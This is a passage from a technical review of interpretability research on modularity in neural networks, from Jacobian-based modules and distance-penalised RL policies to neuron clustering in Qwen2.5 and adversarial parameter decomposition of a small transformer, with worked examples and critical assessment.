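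One of their networks had to decide which of two noisy inputs had the higher average. The method found four modules, two of which tracked the difference between the inputs in opposite directions. Cutting one of these two modules off from the output reduced accuracy to nearly 0% when the first input was higher and had no effect when the second was higher. Cutting off the other had the same effects with the inputs swapped.

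This double dissociation is clean, and it would score highly on Saha and colleagues' index if we treated the two answers as two tasks. But both answers come from a single comparison, which may have stayed intact when the lesion cut the connections that carry one answer to the output. So even a perfect double dissociation doesn't show that a network performs two separate computations.

Tanner and colleagues also asked what determines the boundaries between modules. In simple feedforward networks with few inputs, the signs of a unit's incoming weights predict its module. In recurrent networks, similar incoming weights predicted correlated activity poorly, and similar rows of the Jacobian predicted it better. Units with similar rows respond alike to small disturbances.

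Across 50 networks per task, the average correlation between row similarity and activity correlation was 0.40 for the comparison task and 0.27 for a task with a "go" and a "no-go" signal. These figures used Jacobians averaged along the network's path. With Jacobians taken near fixed points, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.18. Examining only fixed points would therefore miss much of what makes units work together, although even a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

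Module membership also depended on the task. The researchers could tell which task a network trained on both was performing from its division into modules alone. A module found this way may therefore be a temporary grouping, more like the short-lived circuits described earlier than a fixed component.

### How a disturbance spreads through time

A Jacobian covers a single step. To follow an influence for longer, Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, multiplies the Jacobians along the network's path. A small disturbance at time s has the following effect at a later time t:

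P(t, s) = J(t−1) J(t−2) … J(s)

The Green's operator is the collection of these matrices for every pair of times. In the lamp memory, each matrix is a single number. About 0.5% of a small disturbance remains after three steps when the memory is at rest, compared with about 4% when the disturbance comes just before a pulse of +3 flips the bit.

With more units, the operator also shows where a disturbance goes. Consider two linear networks:

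first: x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), y(t+1) = 0.8y(t)

second: x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5y(t), y(t+1) = 0.8y(t)

Both networks have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.8, and they follow the same path if they start from the same x with y at 0. But adding 1 to y never affects x in the first network, while in the second it raises x by 0.5 after one step and 0.85 after two. Recordings of that path and the eigenvalues are therefore not enough to tell the networks apart.

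Hazelden applied this to a 256-unit network trained on Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks. After training, about 35% of the response in MemoryPro was at long delays, compared with 2% in ReactPro, which requires no memory. Before training, the share was about 0.05% in both tasks. Training therefore created long-lasting influence mainly where the task required it.

The operator was less useful for finding shared parts. Hazelden tested how often pairs of task conditions known to share a motif scored as more similar than pairs that don't. The Green's operator ranked the pairs correctly 92% of the time, while task variance, a much simpler measure, did so 94% of the time. Shuffling the motif labels while preserving the task periods still gave 81%, so much of the score comes from distinguishing kinds of task period. Hazelden therefore presents the operator as a complement to other methods. The operator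 is also accurate only for small disturbances, so it may not predict the effect of silencing a whole cluster.

### Whether another network has the same parts

Networks can perform the same task equally well with different internal solutions, which researchers call solution degeneracy. Some differences are trivial. For example, swapping the labels of two units changes the weight matrix but not what the network does, so comparing raw weights would exaggerate the variety. It matters more whether the same computations and motifs appear in each network.

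Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of activation function, size and other settings. The similarities between task periods were more consistent among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, and mostly the same tasks had their own motifs across networks. The arrangement of the fixed points was less consistent. For example, two networks might both reuse fixed points for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, but the points might be arranged differently in each.

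Hazelden also found that the overall organisation of tasks varied between networks, while the motifs for remembering a direction and for integrating a stimulus were among the most stable. Category memory was harder to interpret. Driscoll and colleagues had found that two category tasks shared a pair of attractors, but in Hazelden's analysis the responses to disturbances in these tasks pointed in substantially different directions, so whether two tasks appear to share a part can depend on the measure used.

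Whether tasks are trained together or in sequence also affects how they share units. The 2019 study also trained networks on tasks one after another, using a method that protects weights important to earlier tasks. Most units in these networks took part in both of the tasks that require ignoring a modality, whereas networks trained on all the tasks together had a separate group of units for each. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks looked more like the networks trained in sequence. An engineer who has found a ring that stores directions in one network can reasonably look for a ring in the next, but will have to locate the new ring before trying to edit it.

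## Training a policy to form modules, and finding modules nobody asked for

Instead of searching each new network for its parts, an engineer could train it so that the parts are easy to find. MeMo did this by fixing the boundaries between parts in the architecture. Another way is to penalize connections, so that training determines where the boundaries fall.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this with policies for navigating grids. In the main task, an agent has to reach a goal on a 4-by-4 grid while three balls move at random. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it hits a ball or after 100 steps. A second task extends this to three dimensions, and in a third, the agent has to reach the correct key. The policies are feed-forward networks with two hidden layers, not recurrent networks. They need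 no memory because they receive the positions of everything on the grid at every step.

### A price on long connections

The method gives every neuron a position. Neurons in the same layer lie along a line, and successive layers lie on parallel lines. In an earlier version of the study, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers added this cost to the training loss:

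cost = λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

Here w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If each layer is 1 unit wide and 1 unit from the next, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5λ to the penalty if its connection runs straight across and about 0.71λ if it runs from corner to corner. If all the distances were equal, this would be the ordinary L1 penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero with the same force.

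The later version replaces |w| with log(1 + |w|), which pulls each weight toward 0 with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + |w|). A weight near 0 gets five times the pull of a weight of 4, so training tends to remove many weak connections and keep a few strong ones.

The starting positions are arbitrary, so two neurons that work together may begin at opposite ends of their layers. At regular intervals, the algorithm takes the ten neurons with the largest total weights in each hidden layer, tries swapping each one with every other neuron in its layer, and makes the swap that lowers the penalty most. Suppose a neuron on the far left has a weight of 2 to an output on the far right, and a neuron on the far right has a weight of 2 to an output on the far left. The penalty on these two connections is about 5.66λ, and swapping the neurons lowers it to 4λ. A swap changes only how heavily later training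 penalises each connection, not what the network computes.

The later version phases in the penalty between 20% and 30% of the way through training, when the network has already learned something useful. At 80%, it deletes every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, then finishes training without the penalty.

### Separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement

As λ increased, the grid policies formed two modules, one controlling left and right and the other up and down. The researchers had not specified this division. The modules shared some processing in the first layer of weights and separated in the second and third.

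Separation into modules lowered the policy's return, or total reward. In the earlier version, two modules appeared in some training runs at λ = 0.0004 and in all ten runs above 0.0014. The return fell by 13.7% when modules first appeared and by 20.6% on average once they appeared consistently. At λ = 0.0028, performance began to collapse.

In the later version, the policies rely more and more on the position of the goal as the penalty grows, until they ignore everything else. Beyond a certain strength, return collapses and the network also stops being sparse. In the obstacle tasks, the modules may therefore separate very clearly because the network no longer uses the positions of the balls. An engineer who chose λ by how clearly the modules separated could end up with a less safe policy.

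### Detecting the modules automatically

With 32 or 64 neurons per layer, a person can see the modules in a drawing. To find them without one, Soligo and colleagues started from the modularity score

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − γ k_i k_j / 2m), summed over pairs in the same group

where A_ij is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, k_i is the total strength of neuron i's connections, m is the total for the network, and γ affects the size of the groups. Tanner and colleagues used the same kind of score on correlated activity, whereas here it applies to the weights. The Louvain algorithm moves neurons between groups while this raises Q, then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

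Louvain split each visible module in these policies into several pieces. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the connection strength expected by chance if any two neurons can connect, but in a layered network only neurons in neighbouring layers can connect.

The earlier version therefore also used a spectral method, which splits the network according to the second eigenvector of its connection matrix. For example, four neurons in a row might have connections of strength 1 within the first pair and within the last pair, and a connection of strength 0.1 between the pairs. The second eigenvector is then proportional to (1, 0.95, −0.95, −1), and cutting at the largest gap between values separates the two pairs. The method matched the visible modules well, but the analyst has to decide in advance that there are two.

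The later version used Louvain again, this time on a reduced, internal part of the network, and then adjusted the groups using correlations between neurons' activity. The researchers measured how isolated the groups were and how well they agreed with groups based on activity alone, using the adjusted Rand index for agreement (about 0 for chance agreement, 1 for identical groupings). At λ = 0.11, averaged over the three tasks, the changes raised isolation from 0.80 to 0.94 and agreement from 0.39 to 0.80. Some of the gain in agreement comes from the method itself, because it adjusts the groups using activity correlations.

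A side experiment shows more clearly that structural modules need not match functional ones. Removing the penalty on connections between directly aligned neurons made the modules very isolated, but their agreement with the activity-based groups never exceeded 0.3.

### Disabling one module at a time

To test what each module does, the researchers set its parameters to large negative values and let the policy act.

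| Task | Disabled module | Moves along its axis, before and after | Return, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 2D | Left–right | 51% → 0% | 0.69 → 0.15 |
| Obstacles, 2D | Up–down | 48% → 0% | 0.69 → 0.18 |
| Obstacles, 3D | Left–right | 43% → 6% | 0.77 → 0.45 |
| Obstacles, 3D | Up–down | 21% → 6% | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Obstacles, 3D | Forward–back | 36% → 6% | 0.77 → 0.40 |
| Key, λ = 0.12 | Left–right | 49% → 3% | 0.94 → 0.39 |
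| Key, λ = 0.12 | Up–down | 51% → 2% | 0.94 → 0.35 |
| Key, λ = 0.02 | Left–right | 50% → 28% | 0.99 → 0.16 |
| Key, λ = 0.02 | Up–down | 50% → 5% | 0.99 → 0.40 |

Most rows look like half of a double dissociation. The exception is the key policy with the weaker penalty, which earned the highest return. Disabling its left–right module removed less than half of the left and right moves and reduced its return to 0.16. The stronger penalty lowered performance somewhat but made the modules easier to separate.

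The disappearance of the moves is weaker evidence than it looks, because each module includes the output neurons for its own actions. Large negative parameters in those neurons would suppress the actions whatever the hidden neurons compute. This is close to editing the output, as with the last channels in the Sokoban network.

The remaining module still seems to steer towards the goal along its own axis. An agent that can only move up and down can reach the goal only if the goal is in its column, which is true of 3 of the 15 other squares, or 20% of starts. Returns of 0.15 and 0.18 are most of that maximum. The chance of a collision per move was 8%, slightly below the original network's.

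In the key policy with λ = 0.12, reversing the signs of the up–down module's parameters made 98.6% of moves vertical and cut the return to 0.14. This is consistent with the reversed module steering the agent away from the key, so that the vertical distance never closes and the policy keeps choosing vertical moves.

The researchers also trained policies for Pong, where the paddle moves along one axis and the network formed a single module. Some policies won every game with as few as 37 parameters, compared with 435 before pruning. The remaining connections showed that a policy relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. This shortcut works in training because the opponent follows the ball, but it would fail against a different opponent. When the researchers removed this input and retrained, the policies could still win every game. Other researchers had already found this flaw in Pong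 policies, so the result confirms that a sparse network can reveal a known problem.

### What carries over to recurrent networks

Penalising long connections and moving neurons comes from brain-inspired modular training, which *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarises as an L1 penalty, a distance penalty, and neuron swaps. The method does not require layers, so in a recurrent network each hidden unit can have one position, and the distance penalty can apply to the weights that carry the state from one step to the next. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks this way and found that functional and anatomical clusters emerged together, so units with similar roles ended up near one another.

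Soligo and colleagues cite a similar result from another 2023 study, in which the units of a recurrent network had positions in space and long connections were penalised. The network showed some functional clustering in a simple inference task. Neither network controlled an environment, so we don't yet know whether the method produces useful modules in a recurrent policy.

Recurrence also makes the wiring a less reliable guide, because a weak connection acts at every step. Take two memories, x and y:

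x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.01y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t)

A drawing of the weights would show two separate units, x and y, with a faint line between them. But over 100 steps, this weak connection changes x by the full value of y. A penalty may leave such a connection in place if it does no harm during training, and the connection could then matter in longer episodes.

### Why separate modules can be the cheaper solution

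A penalty that rewards sparse, short connections doesn't explain why the policies divided their work by axis. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of when a network should give each variable its own neurons. They assume that activity cannot be negative and that the network keeps both activity and weights small.

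Suppose a network has to store two variables, s₁ and s₂, that range from −1 to 1. It could use one neuron for each:

z₁ = s₁ + 1, z₂ = s₂ + 1

or it could mix them:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂ + b)/√2, z₂ = (s₁ − s₂ + b)/√2

The constant b has to be just large enough to keep both neurons from going negative. Dividing by √2 makes the weights of the two codes equally large overall. Energy use is the average of z₁² + z₂².

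| Combinations of (s₁, s₂) that occur | Correlation | b | Cost if separate | Cost if mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1), 45% each; (1, −1) and (−1, 1), 5% each | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), 25% each | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Separate neurons are more efficient in the first row, even though the variables are strongly correlated, and mixed neurons are more efficient in the second, even though the variables are uncorrelated. The difference depends on the corners, where both variables reach their extremes together. If inputs can fall there, a mixed neuron needs a large constant to stay above zero, and that constant adds to its activity on every input. If they can't, a smaller constant is enough.

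For a linear network that has to reproduce its inputs, Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition. After subtracting each variable's mean, and choosing signs so that no variable's minimum is further from zero than its maximum, the best code keeps the variables separate if every mixture with weights w satisfies

(min w·s)² + Σ w_i w_j ⟨s_i s_j⟩ > Σ (w_i min s_i)²

The middle sum runs over pairs of different variables, and ⟨s_i s_j⟩ is the average of their product. For w = (1, 1), the first row of the table gives 4 + 1.6 > 2, and the second gives 1 + 0 < 2. The researchers also built a dataset in which removing a single point turned a separate code into a mixed one.

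Nonlinear networks followed the same trend. In one experiment, a network received an image with one bright pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing the extreme combinations from the training data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that kept those combinations. In linear recurrent networks that produced two sine waves, the separation depended on the ratio of the frequencies. The range idea may explain this. If one wave is cos(t) and the other is cos(2t), the second is at +1 whenever the first reaches −1, so they never reach their minimums together.

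The theory may help explain the grid policies, because the horizontal and vertical distances are both extreme when the agent and goal are in opposite corners. The match is inexact, since the theory penalizes activity as well as weights, while the penalty used in the policies applies only to connections. A simple test would be to always start the goal in the agent's row or column. The possible distances would then form a cross, as in the second row of the table, and the two axes should be more likely to share neurons.

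### Sparsity and reusable parts

Distance may not be essential for modules to form. In the grid policies, Soligo and colleagues found that distance and swapping made modules more isolated, but this effect shrank as the overall penalty grew. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) gave neurons no positions. They trained feed-forward networks to compute five results from the same two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b).

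To find the weights that matter for each result, they silenced each weight in turn and measured the change in the output. They then kept only the most important weights for one result, at most a quarter of each weight matrix, and silenced the rest. Without a penalty, the remaining weights only partly preserved the target result. With a strong L1 penalty, far fewer weights preserved it almost fully, while accuracy on the other results fell. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger parts that worked less well.

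They also connected these parts in new ways without retraining. Passing the output of the addition part to the multiplication part computes a(a + b), and so does adding the outputs of the squaring and multiplication parts. At the two strongest penalties shown, both combinations matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). This is better evidence of modularity than silencing alone, because the parts still work in an arrangement the network never used in training.

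The specialisation was strongest in the deepest hidden layer and weakest in the first, much as in the grid policies. Both kinds of network have separate outputs for each function, which may be where the division starts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the tasks and their outputs, and it is unclear whether comparable parts would form without this. They cite a 2026 study of recurrent networks that linked modularity to the tasks, the network's capacity and how its connections grow.

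### Whether wiring reveals function

Soligo and colleagues treat structural modularity as necessary but not sufficient for functional modularity. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether it is sufficient, using toy networks whose structure they could control precisely. They found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation. For example, if two densely connected groups both receive all the inputs, each can learn half of every task.

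Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found the same gap in larger networks. They define clusterability as the share of the squared weights that lies within clusters:

C = Σ W_ij² within clusters / Σ W_ij² overall

The two leaky memories described earlier would score 0.99995. Ordinary networks score poorly. The best two clusters the researchers found in an image classifier had a C of only about 0.6, where random clusters would give 0.5.

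They then divided layers into four arbitrary blocks and trained networks with a penalty to raise C. In a small transformer that learned modular addition, they could separate the blocks completely without harming performance. In an image classifier, some blocks became specialised, including one that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Clusters in a classifier trained without the penalty specialised too, so this specialisation is not strong evidence that the training worked. When they trained the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, the blocks hardly specialised by category with or without the penalty, and the modular version performed worse.

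That comparison is important for any claim about modules because an ablation that harms one function shows that the chosen group matters, but ablating an arbitrary group of the same size might do the same harm. The axis modules in the grid policies are more convincing than the truck block because they divide the task the same way across training runs.

The penalty did have one clear benefit, which was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that wasn't needed to recognise a given image class. Without the penalty, the remaining circuits had 61% more parameters on average. The connections between blocks make up only about 0.4% of the network, so removing them cannot explain the difference. Structural modules may therefore make a network quicker to analyse even if no module has a role that a person can name.

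### Grouping the neurons of Qwen2.5

Nobody trained Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, to form modules of this kind. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for them in three Qwen2.5 models, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. They grouped neurons by the texts that activate them, without using the connections between them.

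They recorded how strongly each neuron responds to each text and standardised the values so that neurons are comparable. The method then divides the neurons and the texts together into K modules, each with a set of neurons U_k and a set of texts S_k. It maximises the product of two quantities:

ξ = average activation over all neuron–text pairs in the same module

B = K / Σ 1/(|U_k| |S_k|)

The first rewards neurons that respond strongly to their own module's texts, and the second rewards modules of similar size. For example, with four neurons and four texts, two modules of two neurons and two texts each give B = 4. If one module has three of each and the other has one of each, B = 1.8, so the uneven division scores higher only if its average activation is at least 2.2 times as high.

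Testing every division would be impossible, so the algorithm starts from a standard clustering. It goes through the neurons one at a time, moving each to whichever module raises the objective most, then does the same with the texts. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves.

The method scored higher on this objective than five other clustering algorithms, as expected, since the others don't optimise it. Yu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using category labels that weren't used to form the groups. They summarised each text by the average activation of each module and trained a linear classifier to predict the text's category from those averages. On the 3B model, accuracy was 74.3% with ten modules, compared with 72.6% for the best alternative, and 81.7% with 15 modules, compared with 77.5%. The groups therefore carry some information about the topics, though groups from ordinary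 clustering carry most of it too. As with any linear probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the groups separately.

### What changes with 10, 15 or 20 modules

Yu and colleagues chose the number of modules, K, by hand. To name the modules, they used language models to summarise the texts that activated each one most. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at K = 10, 15 and 20. As K rose from 10 to 20, several narrower modules replaced the one for algorithmic programming, including one for code analysis and debugging and another for software and system programming. Modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a general writing module. The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model.

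The names fit a hierarchy, but similar names don't show that the smaller modules are made up of neurons from the larger one. Counting how many neurons in the three writing modules were also in the original writing module would test this.

Their figures for the 3B model also show how much the method decides in advance. The fourth column is calculated from the first and third:

| K | ξ | B (millions) | B × K² (millions) | Classifier accuracy |
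|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.533 | 106.8 | 2,670 | 55.5% |
| 10 | 0.784 | 26.5 | 2,650 | 74.3% |
| 15 | 0.964 | 11.8 | 2,655 | 81.7% |
| 20 | 1.107 | 6.6 | 2,640 | 81.4% |

If K modules were all the same size, B would equal the total number of neuron–text pairs divided by K², so B × K² would be constant. This product varies by only about 1%, which suggests that the modules are nearly equal in size at every K. There is no obvious reason for a language model to devote as many neurons to translation as to programming.

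Researchers cannot use the objective to choose K either. The product of ξ and B falls from 56.9 million at K = 5 to 7.3 million at K = 20 only because the modules get smaller. The classifier's accuracy slightly favors stopping at K = 15, but that accuracy depends on which categories the researchers used as labels.

### Found or imposed

Some of the structure is in the model, since neurons respond together to related texts and the algorithm was not given the topics that recur at every K. But the number of modules, their similar sizes and their lack of overlap come from the method. Yu and colleagues say earlier work found considerable overlap between the neurons serving different functions, and they present their own modules as decoupled. Their method assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so it would return non-overlapping groups even if every neuron served several functions. They describe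 this assignment as a simplification that identifies each neuron's main role.

The choice of texts also matters, because a collection without code could not produce a programming module. The researchers also report that related modules lie close together in a map of the neurons. These neurons have no physical location apart from their layer, so closeness on the map probably reflects similar activity, which the algorithm already used to group them. Running the same algorithm on shuffled activations would show how much apparent order it produces when no real order exists.

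For now, these groups are better described as clusters of activity than as functional modules. To test whether the programming group has a separate function, researchers could silence it, measure the model's performance on code, mathematics and translation, and compare the results with silencing random groups of the same size. The same experiment could help choose K, the number of groups. If silencing the creative-writing group damages creative writing but not formal writing, that is a good reason to divide writing into smaller modules. If it damages both, ten modules may describe the model better than twenty.

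## A language model split into pieces of its weights

Yu and colleagues sorted whole neurons into groups. Parameter decomposition instead treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. It does not assume that neurons, attention heads or layers mark the boundaries between parts. A component can contain part of the value of many different weights, so two components can share all their neurons.

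The idea relies on networks not using all their weights on every input. If a ReLU unit is off, for example, its outgoing weights have no effect. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the latest version of the method, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. They look for components that meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
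- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- Removing the components an input doesn't need, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

### A matrix with two pieces

The method builds components from rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A rank-one matrix UVᵀ measures how much of the input lies along the direction V and outputs that multiple of U. Take the matrix

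W = (3 1; 1 3)

It is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

A = (2 2; 2 2), B = (1 −1; −1 1)

A responds to the sum of the two inputs and B to their difference.

| Input | Output of W | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Removable piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | B |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | A |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | neither |

A drawing of the weights would show no boundary, because every input neuron connects to every output neuron. We could also split W by columns, into (3 0; 1 0) and (0 1; 0 3), with one piece for each input neuron. These pieces also have rank one and add up to W, but the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) each need both of them. The best split therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. A and B meet the second requirement better if the network receives only (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the columns do if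 it receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The third requirement matters when pieces cancel. Suppose the next layer outputs the first number minus the second, which is 0 for the input (1, 1). The first column piece contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to this output, and the second contributes 1 − 3 = −2. Removing just one changes the output to −2 or 2, so both count as needed. Removing both leaves the output at 0, so an analyst who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A and B each contribute 0, so we can remove either or both.

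### From attributions to random removal

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with it. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. The analyst had to choose in advance how many components each input would use, and the method recovered known mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. It also estimated each component's importance from gradients, which describe small changes and can misjudge the effect of removing a whole component.

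Stochastic parameter decomposition instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

A piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to specify, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate computations in superposition.

Each piece has a causal importance g for each input, between 0 and 1. If g = 0, removing any amount of the piece should leave the output unchanged. If g = 1, the whole piece has to stay. To test this, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

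m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of it, and one with g = 0 can keep any amount.

Measuring g directly would mean testing every combination of removals, so the researchers train a second network to predict it. One part of the loss penalises differences between the outputs of the masked and original networks, which raises g for pieces that matter. Another part penalises g itself, so it should stay high only for pieces whose removal changes the output. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues used this method to recover the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two on which the attribution-based method had worked poorly.

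### Why adversarial removal is a harder test

Random masks mostly test the average case. For the two column pieces above, random masks change the output by 2(m₁ − m₂), which is typically about 0.8 and at most 2. If 100 such pairs contribute to one output, most of the random changes cancel, and the total is typically about 8. But if someone chooses every mask to push the output in the same direction, the total is 200. Random sampling would almost never find that combination, so a decomposition could pass the random test with 200 important pieces marked as unneeded.

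Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 version, adds an optimiser that adjusts r to make the masked network's output as wrong as possible. The pieces and the predictions of g must then improve until the output stays accurate under these removals too. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this step, adversarial masks could make the output worse than random.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, however. In a network with superposition, unused pieces add small errors that normally cancel, and an adversary could keep the positive errors while removing the negative ones. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary use one r per piece for a whole batch of texts. This favours faults that recur across texts over noise in a single text.

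The full loss has five terms:

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_remainder

The first two compare the outputs of the masked and original models using the KL divergence, which is 0 if both give the same probability to every next token (a word or fragment of text). The third adds up the causal importances, each raised to a power p that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training.

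The fourth term splits up pieces that do two unrelated jobs. A piece needed at s positions in a batch adds a penalty of roughly s log₂(1 + s). One piece needed at 512 positions therefore adds about 4,609, while two pieces needed at 256 positions each add about 4,099 in total. The importance term alone doesn't favor the split, because it is 512 in both cases.

The fifth term shrinks the remainder, the part of each weight matrix that the pieces leave out. The pieces and the remainder add up to the exact matrix, but the method always treats the remainder as unneeded, so the masks can remove it.

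### The 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain about 28 million weights, but not the matrix that converts tokens into vectors and back.

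The method allowed up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicted new text under different masks, with the remainder left out each time.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
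| Random removal of unneeded pieces | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. The comparable figure for the GPT-4 feature dictionary described earlier was about 10%, though the dictionary replaced the activations of only one layer, while the pieces here replace all 24 matrices. This favours parameter decomposition, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

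The decomposition does much worse against a strong adversary. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would diverge from the original by at most about 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces are essential to the model. The decomposition therefore only partly meets the third requirement.

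Bushnaq and colleagues reply that robustness matters for the combinations of pieces someone might remove when studying or editing the model. This is reasonable for a single edit. But they also want to combine explanations of individual inputs into an explanation of the whole model, which requires that the pieces used for one input do not disturb another. They don't know how much robustness that requires.

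### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP, trained so that only a few of its units are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and compared the resulting model with one that used only the needed pieces of the weights. For the same number of active elements, the pieces increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting those elements.

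That comparison favoured the pieces because they were trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones outperformed the pieces, increasing the loss by 0.18 rather than 0.32 to 0.42.

However, these transcoders did poorly under conditions they weren't trained on. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that contained errors from earlier replaced layers. Testing either kind under the other condition increased the loss by 1.6 to 3.5. With the pieces, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions, and also when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. The pieces are therefore more reliable than the transcoders in unfamiliar conditions, but accuracy is not their advantage.

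The pieces also show little feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. For one type of transcoder, 57% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 matched more than one feature in a dictionary of about 32,000. For two decompositions with a similar difference in capacity, the figure was 2.7%. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity rose eightfold.

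### Attention pieces that span several heads

An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and a better match lets more information through. If we split the query and key matrices into pieces, each comparison becomes an exact sum over pairs of pieces. Leaving out the adjustment for distance, the score is

Σ (V_q·x)(U_q·U_k)(V_k·x′)

where x is the activation at the current position, x′ is the activation at the earlier one, and the sum runs over query pieces q and key pieces k. The pieces belong to a layer's whole matrix, so one piece can contribute to all six of its heads.

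In one layer, Bushnaq and colleagues traced previous-token attention to a query piece and a key piece that are active on almost every token and interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. Researchers usually attribute previous-token attention to a particular head, but this pair acts across several heads, so an analyst studying one head at a time would see only part of it.

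Another query piece in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". One key piece responds to "it", and another mainly to "there". Together, the three pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The query piece also responds strongly to the verb in "she is", but its causal importance there is usually low, because neither key piece matches anything earlier in the sentence. Judged by its activity alone, the query piece would look like a general verb detector. The mechanism sometimes wrongly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

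### How the model predicts "her" and a closing bracket

The researchers study a single prediction by keeping only the pieces necessary for it and estimating how strongly each piece affects the others. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers look for the necessary pieces both with and without an adversary.

| Method of selection | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability under adversarial removal of the others |
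|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two interpretable pathways. One carries information from "princess" to the position of "lost", where it favours a female pronoun. The other detects the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun as the next word. The same pathways stand out among the 150 pieces. Removing the first pathway's last attention piece from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

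The six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they omit the pathways that favour other words. The adversarial result shows that the prediction depends on much more than these six pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by masking parts of a network. They don't claim to understand all 150 pieces.

For "The prince lost his crown", selection with an adversary kept 160 pieces, 95 of which were also kept at the same positions for the first sentence. Selection without an adversary again kept six. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six pieces kept for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something in the sentence contradicts it. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of two sentences.

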